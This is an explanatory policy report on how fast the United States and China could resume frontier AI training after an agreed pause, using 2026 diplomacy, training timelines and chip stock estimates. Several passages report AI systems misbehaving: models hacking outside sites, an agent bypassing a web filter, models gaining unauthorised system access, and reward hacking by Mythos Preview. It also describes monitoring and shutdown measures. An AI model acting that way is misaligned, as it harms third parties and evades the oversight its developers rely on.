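# How fast the United States and China could restart frontier AI training after a pause

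## What a US–China pause would stop, and how the two sides rank today

No pause on AI development is in force between the United States and China. A pause would be an agreed halt to training models more capable than the best that exist when the agreement begins. Researchers and policy groups have proposed several versions, mostly out of fear that developers will soon build systems they cannot control. A pause would end either when the governments decide that it is safe to go on or when the deal breaks down. The restart is the period from when training becomes legal again until one side has a model beyond the old frontier. Its likely length and winner matter before anyone signs, because neither government will readily accept a deal that it expects to leave it behind.

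### The state of the talks

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

The pressure to go further came from inside the industry. In July OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, disclosed that models still in internal use had hacked other organisations' sites. Both companies halted training on their new models and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By early September more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier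 of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It does not specify how development would be paced, so a negotiator cannot tell from it which activities would stop.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw some hope in this reasoning, since Chinese cooperation might change the answer. Trump has since given a different reason that Chinese cooperation could not remove. At the White House summit later in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*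 (2026).

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held a first round of talks on AI during trade negotiations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September and agreed to hold another by the end of November, according to a Chinese commerce ministry text published by Wallstreetcn, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced the arrangement as the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". In this name, "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and the Chinese ministry simply called it an AI dialogue. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to report.

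Those gaps became the proposed agenda for the November talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, suggested that the two sides define "major risk", agree on which incidents each must report and how fast, and bring more countries into the discussion. Wallstreetcn carried the post as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. On 10 November Bessent added an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, but none of these proposals would limit training.

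Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi did not offer a pause, which would go much further than coordination on safety. Afterwards, Bessent singled out an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) reported that the next round of the US–China AI dialogue was set for that month. The two presidents are due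 to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Training, inference and the chips they run on

Today's AI models are very large collections of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The model produces an output, a program scores it, and the training software adjusts the weights so that the next output scores a little better. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and the model answers users. People in the field measure both training and inference in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). They use "compute" loosely to mean either the number of operations a task takes or the capacity to perform them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

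Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips designed to do simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. A company that keeps answering users' questions during a pause therefore keeps running many of the machines it would later need for training.

Training and inference also overlap. Developers now do a good part of training by having a model attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed, and producing those attempts is inference. An inspector who found a data center running inference would still have to find out whether the outputs were being used for training.

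Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision commonly used for training. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100s. A thousand H100s running at full speed would perform 10^24 operations in about twelve days. Real training runs take perhaps two or three times as long as this calculation suggests, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

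High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, shortens that wait. Manufacturers stack memory chips in layers and package them beside the processor, so that data reaches it fast enough to keep it busy. An accelerator without HBM may have a high rated speed and still run slowly in practice. H100-equivalents count only arithmetic speed, which is the same for the H200 and the H100, but the H200 has more and faster HBM and outperforms the older chip on many jobs. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under American licenses, as Bessent told reporters in November.

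### Three kinds of pause

A bare agreement to stop frontier training leaves open what happens to the chips, the factories and the building sites, and the restart depends heavily on that. Three versions cover most of the possibilities:

- Pause A, training only. Developers stop training models beyond the frontier. They go on serving users, chipmakers go on producing accelerators, and construction firms go on building data centers.
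- Pause B, a full freeze. Training stops, and so do the manufacture of accelerators and the construction of data centers to hold them.
- Pause C, training stops and chips flow. Developers stop frontier training, and the two countries loosen the chip trade between them as part of the bargain.

After a training-only pause, each country would restart with everything it had built during the pause, so the one that built faster would gain. A full freeze would leave both with roughly the chips they had on the day it began. The chip-trade version would add foreign accelerators to China's stock, and negotiators would have to settle how many.

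The best-known recent proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is closest to Pause A. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task) from 2030 to 2040. They hold back algorithmic progress, which is the discovery of ways to get a more capable model out of the same compute, but let the supply of compute keep growing, so most of the remaining advance comes from hardware. Strictly speaking, this is a slowdown, since models keep improving. A restart from Plan A would mean lifting the limits on how fast they improve.

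Readers of the scenario disagreed about whether the limit would hold. In the comments on the announcement, one objected that Plan A requires researchers' ideas to be fully public, so someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superhuman system on modest hardware. Another replied that this overstated the problem because the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. A third doubted that a small laboratory could make such a discovery, arguing that roughly 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having large amounts of compute for experiments. That figure is a commenter's guess, but if it is roughly right, controlling large data centers would also control most algorithmic progress.

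The publicity rule has a further consequence for the restart. If both countries know the same methods on the day the limit lifts, what separates them is mainly how much hardware each has and how well each uses it. And the limit may well lift badly. The same reader who gave the 90% figure took the authors to expect that the treaty would eventually fall apart and the arms race resume, with the years gained going to research on keeping AI under control. (The growth of compute under Plan A has dangers of its own, which belong with the subject of compute overhang.)

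The 2025 draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is much stricter about training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence until its developers can make it safe. A coalition led by the two countries would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing models. The coalition would locate existing accelerators and track new ones as they leave the factory. Because this plan presupposes that factories keep making accelerators, it too is a Pause A on the hardware side. Nobody could keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000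 in 2025 and, at full speed, would need only about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24.

The threshold affects who leads at the restart. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. The prohibition would begin at a twentieth of that, far below today's frontier, so the country that was behind could not lawfully train models to match the leader's while the agreement lasted. If the ceiling were set at the level of today's best models instead, the leader would have to stop there, while the other country could lawfully keep training and, given enough time, close the gap in capability.

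Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on AI algorithms, since better algorithms would let developers do more under the same threshold. They think this restriction is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. Their possible conditions for lifting the agreement include years of success in alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and the creation of a globally monitored development project. A race between the two national industries would be more likely if the agreement collapsed than if it ended as they plan. They concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

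In the same discussion, a staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the AI 2040 scenario, described a variant similar to Pause B that he called "Plan A*". It would heavily restrict the supply of compute but let algorithmic research continue, slowed by the shortage of chips. He guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Plan A* would not stop production altogether, so a full freeze is best treated as the extreme case.

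Pause C is currently more a plausible bargain than a written plan. Beijing has long complained that American export controls are meant to hold back Chinese development, and easier access to chips is an obvious thing for it to ask for in return for stopping. Scher and colleagues propose something partly similar. They would offer countries that join access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would aim export controls mainly at states outside the agreement, which China would lead jointly with the United States. American policy is moving in the opposite direction. After the November restrictions, Bessent said approvingly that remote access had been curtailed. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that AI chips and export controls were still among the big disputes between the two governments when the presidents met there.

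### Who would be ahead when a pause began

The United States leads, and analysts usually measure its lead in months. The capability lead is the time between one country's best model reaching a given level and the other's reaching it. To measure it, analysts choose a scale, usually an index that combines scores on many benchmark tests, and plot the score of each country's best model over time. If an American model first scored 50 in January and a Chinese model first scored 50 in July, the lead at that level was six months.

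Two published estimates of how far China trails are close. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, based on comparisons by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. In January 2026 Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with individual gaps from four to fourteen. The estimates agree better than that range suggests, because the gap at any one time changes whenever either side releases a strong model, and averaging smooths out those changes. Both estimates concern models, whereas Bessent was talking about chips when he said in November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind".

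Companies often have a capability before they release it, so release dates can make the measured American lead too large or too small. Developers keep their newest models to themselves at first, and in 2026 the American government lengthened the wait. According to the Center for American Progress, it kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, but exempted Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from its framework for frontier models. These delays make the American lead look smaller in an index based on public releases. Chinese companies may hold unreleased models too, and outsiders cannot easily tell which side has more.

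The White House accuses Chinese companies of adversarial distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one without its owner's permission. Distillation can bring a model close to the original's test scores at a fraction of the cost. To the extent the accusation is true, the lag in months reflects how quickly Chinese developers can follow an existing American model, and it may understate how long they would need to reach the same level unaided. During a pause there would be no new American models to follow, and the first model past the old frontier would have to come from a company's own research and chips.

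The ranking is quite different by compute share, the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity that each country's firms own or can use. American firms have several times the share of Chinese firms, and that kind of lead does not disappear in six months.

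## The steps from permission to train to a new frontier model

The larger American share of compute would help at a restart only in the steps that more chips can shorten, and some steps are mostly engineering and testing. Once training is legal again, a developer decides whether it is ready, moves machines from serving users back to training, and tests and repairs them. It then resumes an interrupted run or starts a new one. The next step is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, followed by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. The developer then tests the model for safety and releases it.

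### The decision to resume

A developer with legal permission to train may still have its own reasons to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily halted some training in 2026, and those halts are the closest documented precedents for a restart.

After its models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, in July, OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way of running code and then examined the remaining jobs one by one, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. During that time, engineers attacked their own research environments to find weaknesses and extended monitoring to more jobs. When OpenAI announced these measures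 on 18 August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Many jobs involving Astra, a model then close to release, were also on hold until they could move to better-isolated machines.

The new monitoring uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the short unit of text in which a model writes) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Once an alert reaches staff, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the job. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Since RL consists largely of inference, a developer with a fixed number of chips would get about a sixth fewer attempts under such rules.

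The second halt began on 20 September. An agent working on a search task was meant to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the domain-name filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and again tested the system by attacking it. Training resumed on 1 October after eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The halt may have been shorter for most of the affected work, because Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt the other work to about 25 September. OpenAI told Condon that it expected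 to have to pause again.

By November OpenAI was training in environments with no internet connection. Its monitoring automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet anyway, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Three days before the October restart, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. If regulators adopted that idea, every restart would include writing and reviewing these documents.

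Anthropic stopped less of its training. After it found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests, it paused the riskier RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. (An RL environment is a set of tasks, with tools and scoring rules, on which a model practises.) Engineers used the time to build an automated classifier that flags attempts to break out of the environment. Most RL was running again by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier.

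In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the company's next frontier model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and it moved more than 100 technical staff to such projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

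Most of the work that filled these halts does not require frontier training. During a pause of years, a developer could isolate its machines, build its monitoring and write its safety documents, and then need only days to decide. Tests on newly trained smaller models would be harder to do early. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it trained such models to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. If the ban's threshold were as low as the 10^24 FLOP in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, developers could not lawfully gather much of that evidence until the pause ended.

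Governments might also lift the pause in stages. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text, and cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would leave that stage of training unrestricted. Staged limits would spread a restart over the months it took to reach the milestones. If the agreement collapsed, developers would not have to wait for milestones, and a developer that cared more about safety than its rivals would start later than they did.

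### Getting the machines back

After a pause on training only, many of the accelerators that a developer needs would be busy serving users. Taking them back is mostly a commercial problem, because engineers could probably change the software in hours or days, but the developer would still have users to serve. In September 2026, demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company in that position could restart training quickly only if it turned customers away or if new chips arrived at the right moment.

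Pretraining needs thousands of chips on one very fast network, because they must exchange results many times a minute. Inference can run on small groups of chips in scattered buildings. Some machines that served users during the pause would therefore be of little use for a large pretraining run, though they could still do the inference part of RL.

Testing and repair take longer the more the hardware has changed. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, and over 54 days the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Engineers had automated most of the recovery, and the run still made progress more than 90% of the time. In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started training on a completely new cluster in Memphis 19 days after the first rack arrived, which was fast. A cluster that had run inference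 throughout the pause would probably need less time. One that had been switched off for years might need more, since nobody would know which parts had failed until the machines were under load.

Most of this can happen while the decision to resume is still being made. A ban on training would not stop engineers from running diagnostic jobs on their clusters unless the agreement also restricted large groups of connected chips.

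### Resuming an old run or starting afresh

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can continue from them later. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in reinforcement learning, was reward hacking, which means finding ways to earn the reward without doing the task. The model had started writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared, changed the environments and resumed training.

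A checkpoint preserves almost all of a run's progress after a halt of a few weeks, but it may be of little use after several years, because better methods would let a new run overtake it with less compute. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of training costs on LessWrong, guesses that using methods new in 2026 is equivalent to having about three times as much compute. If a run had used 10^26 operations before the pause, a new run with methods three times as efficient would reach the same level with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which would take days on a large cluster.

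How much methods improve during a pause depends on its terms. Scher and colleagues would also restrict algorithmic research, which would preserve the value of old checkpoints and give an advantage to whoever had the best ones when training stopped. Developers could also continue pretraining an older model instead of training a new one from scratch. Nesov infers from loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic that both companies are probably already doing this.

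### How long pretraining takes

The length of a run follows from a short formula:

run time = operations needed / (number of chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved)

Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations and a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and the run achieves 40% of it. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 25% of peak, it would take 46 days.

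The 40% allows for the time chips spend waiting for data. As a check, the formula gives 67 days for Meta's run, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 16,384 H100s. The run lasted longer than the 54 days covered by Meta's fault records.

| Operations needed | 20,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 14 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 10^26 | 145 days | 29 days | 6 days |
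| 3 × 10^26 | 14 months | 87 days | 17 days |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 6 years | 14 months | 87 days |

All the entries assume 40% of peak. The right-hand column is optimistic, because larger clusters usually achieve a lower fraction.

Companies keep the figures secret, so until recently outsiders had to guess which row described current models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These include some models that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably fewer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, backslashN reported.

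"Most" leaves room for exceptions, which matter here because a restart ends with a model beyond the old frontier. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more. He guesses 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10^27 for the run that Anthropic has put off until January. Both figures are an outsider's estimates based on prices and hardware, and he had just halved his estimate of the compute behind an earlier Claude model after the disclosure. Operation counts are also an imperfect measure, because newer chips do low-precision arithmetic much faster than the standard kind, so two runs with the same count can differ in cost and value.

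Still, 100,000 H100-equivalents is a small part of either country's stock, and it is enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations every month. The 29-day run uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That is between 1% and 2% of the almost $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). But finishing a run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations in three months would take 500,000 H100-equivalents, a much larger share of China's stock than of America's.

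The rest of the compute goes to serving users, RL, experiments and runs that never become products. This is where a larger total helps at a restart. Suppose a developer wants to try ten versions of a model, each needing 10^26 operations. With a million H100-equivalents, it can train all ten at once and choose the best after 29 days. With 100,000, it must either train them one after another, which takes more than nine months, or train only one without knowing whether it is the best. Experiments also produce better methods that reduce the compute later runs need. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms, and that he expects AI systems that do algorithmic research to speed progress further even if runs do not grow much.

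A country's frontier developers could not immediately use all of its AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that the five AI developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the total, but their AI laboratories used perhaps 15%, because cloud customers and the systems that recommend posts and videos used much of the rest. A government that wanted a faster restart could order companies to hand over machines, but the machines' current users would lose access.

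Small runs also make it harder to know when a restart has begun. At 10^25 operations, a tenth of Anthropic's figure, 20,000 H100-equivalents would finish in two weeks. backslashN called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and that the pause it proposes could not last as long. Nesov answered that the danger depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that even with the improved methods of 2026, matching Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 operations, and matching its successor would take more.

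McCandlish has made a similar point about American law. According to IT之家, he said that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. A pause that banned only training runs above 10^26 would leave much of what Anthropic did in 2026 legal, so there would be less to restart.

### Reinforcement learning, safety testing and release

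RL has no standard length, because a developer can continue it for as long as the model keeps improving. Mythos Preview was in RL in February 2026, and by early April Anthropic considered the model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. This suggests that RL takes weeks or a few months for a frontier model, though Anthropic has not published when RL began or ended.

Preparing the RL environments can take as long as the training. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat,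 and reinstated them only after repair. Little of this work requires a frontier model to be in training, so a developer could build and check environments during a pause. A country whose companies had done so would begin RL with a large stock of good tasks, an advantage that chip counts don't measure.

RL can also overlap with pretraining. Developers can begin RL on an intermediate checkpoint to find out what works, then move to the finished model when it is ready.

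Safety testing varies in length more than any other step. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety work. Four years later, OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and the model was on sale within five weeks, by 11 September. Competition had become much fiercer in between. Testing can also stop for a time. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until it had set new rules for the testers.

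A government can delay a model's release even when the developer is ready. On 12 June 2026 the White House barred all foreign nationals, inside the United States or abroad, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The order did not restrict training, and the company still had the models, so a similar order after a pause would delay public access without changing which country was ahead. As a race between the two countries, a restart therefore ends when training produces the model, and testing matters mainly when it sends developers back to train again.

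The steps up to that point would take roughly seven months if done one after another: six weeks to decide, three weeks to prepare a cluster, three months of pretraining and two months of RL. A developer that had prepared its safeguards, clusters and environments during the pause, and needed only 10^26 operations, could overlap the remaining steps and finish in perhaps two months. The RL estimate is the weakest part of both figures.

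### From halts of weeks to a pause of years

The 2026 halts show that a company can stop and restart frontier training without losing much. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its August announcement, and it restarted training in October after repairing a known fault. But the same engineers returned to the same machines and checkpoints, and much of the company's other work had continued during the halts. A pause of several years would change all of that. Researchers who know how to keep a very large training run going might have left for other work. The accelerators would be a newer generation on which nobody had trained a frontier model, and engineers would have to rewrite much of the software.

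The halts also mostly affected RL and models that use tools. Only Anthropic's six-week delay affects pretraining, and it will not end before January. In every case, the company itself decided when its safeguards were good enough, while a rival was gaining on it. Under a treaty, two governments that distrust each other would have to agree on that decision.

All these cases are American. Chinese developers may have stopped runs for safety reasons without announcing it. Their ordinary runs are better documented. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, pretrained its V3 model in 2024 in under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The best-known interruption in China had a technical cause. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but had returned to Nvidia chips for training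 after persistent faults. The attempt helped delay R2's launch, which had been planned for May. That setback lasted months, compared with days or weeks for OpenAI's halts, and a Chinese developer that had to change chip suppliers during a long pause could face the same problem as soon as it restarted training.

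## Chips each side already owns when the pause ends

On the day a pause ends, developers can train only on chips that already exist, and American companies have far more of them. At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, and American cloud companies accounted for roughly 16 million. Chinese companies had legally bought or made just over 1 million, had perhaps 0.7 million more from smugglers, and rented about another million in data centers abroad. All of these figures are estimates, and the Chinese ones are the least certain.

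### The world's stock and who owns it

Google is the largest single owner of AI chips. At the end of 2025 it had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the big American hyperscalers (companies that run the largest data centers), together held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies combined held just over 5%, less than any one of the top hyperscalers.

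Chip designers rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from revenue and prices and checks the results against any shipment figures the designers disclose. Epoch AI divides the chips among owners using capital spending, analysts' estimates and evidence about large data centers. Most of its 90% ranges run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. It counts chips when the designer delivers them, and installing them can take weeks or months more, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. It does not subtract chips that have failed. To convert between chip types, it uses peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and takes each manufacturer's specifications at face value.

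A newer count, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (data last updated 12 November 2026), tracks chips by location instead of owner. Based on customs records and Chinese production figures, it puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. China's share is twice the earlier 5%, probably because the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China to about 9% of the 2025 total. Some of this smuggling can show up in customs records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

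The world total has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity over a year. At that pace, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become about 50 million at the end of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, more than all the chips inside China at the start of the year.

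### Where China's chips came from

The most detailed breakdown is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It covers purchases through 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Huawei and other Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
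| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million, which matches Epoch AI's figures for chips inside China, but this is weak evidence because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei numbers from Epoch AI. Two other checks are more independent. A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, estimated the compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second) at the end of 2025. If officials counted 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s.

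Almost half of the legal purchases, measured in H100-equivalents, are H20s. Nvidia designed this chip for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, and sold about 1.5 million of them before April 2025. An H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H200 but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it is good for running models but slow at training them. Moving H20s to training at a restart would gain China little, but they could take over serving users and free better chips for training.

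Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest case is an American indictment of employees of Supermicro, a server maker, over $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Another concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centers appear to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Assuming that investigators find about a quarter of smuggled chips, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, gives a central estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each sells, and gave 700,000. Combining the two gave 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

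Smuggled chips are probably less useful for training than their speed suggests. Nvidia would not service a large cluster built from them, and many dealers sell in lots of a few dozen or a few hundred, far too few for pretraining. They matter more for verifying a pause. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors locate existing accelerators, so Chinese firms would have to declare chips that reached them in breach of American law. If they did not, China could restart training with chips the United States had never counted.

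Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents. The rest came from companies such as Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025 and pushed Nvidia below 60% of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. That unit count makes the industry look larger than it is, because on ChinaTalk's figures the average Chinese chip equals only about 0.4 of an H100.

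### What China was allowed to import in 2026, and what arrived

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began reviewing licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. The United States charges a 25% tariff on each H200 as it passes through the country on its way from the Taiwanese factory to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It reportedly capped each at 75,000 chips (King, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026), so together they could import up to 750,000.

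Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling and export controls, forecast in early 2026 that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year. A B300 is a Blackwell chip with about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so his forecast comes to roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. He expected legal H200s to supply about 60% of that total, or some 480,000 chips. Huawei's Ascends would supply another 25%, and the rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Chinese proxies.

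China received well under half of the H200s that Grunewald expected. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips, which fits the same report's statement that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Even if earlier quarters brought another 90,000, the total would be about 180,000.

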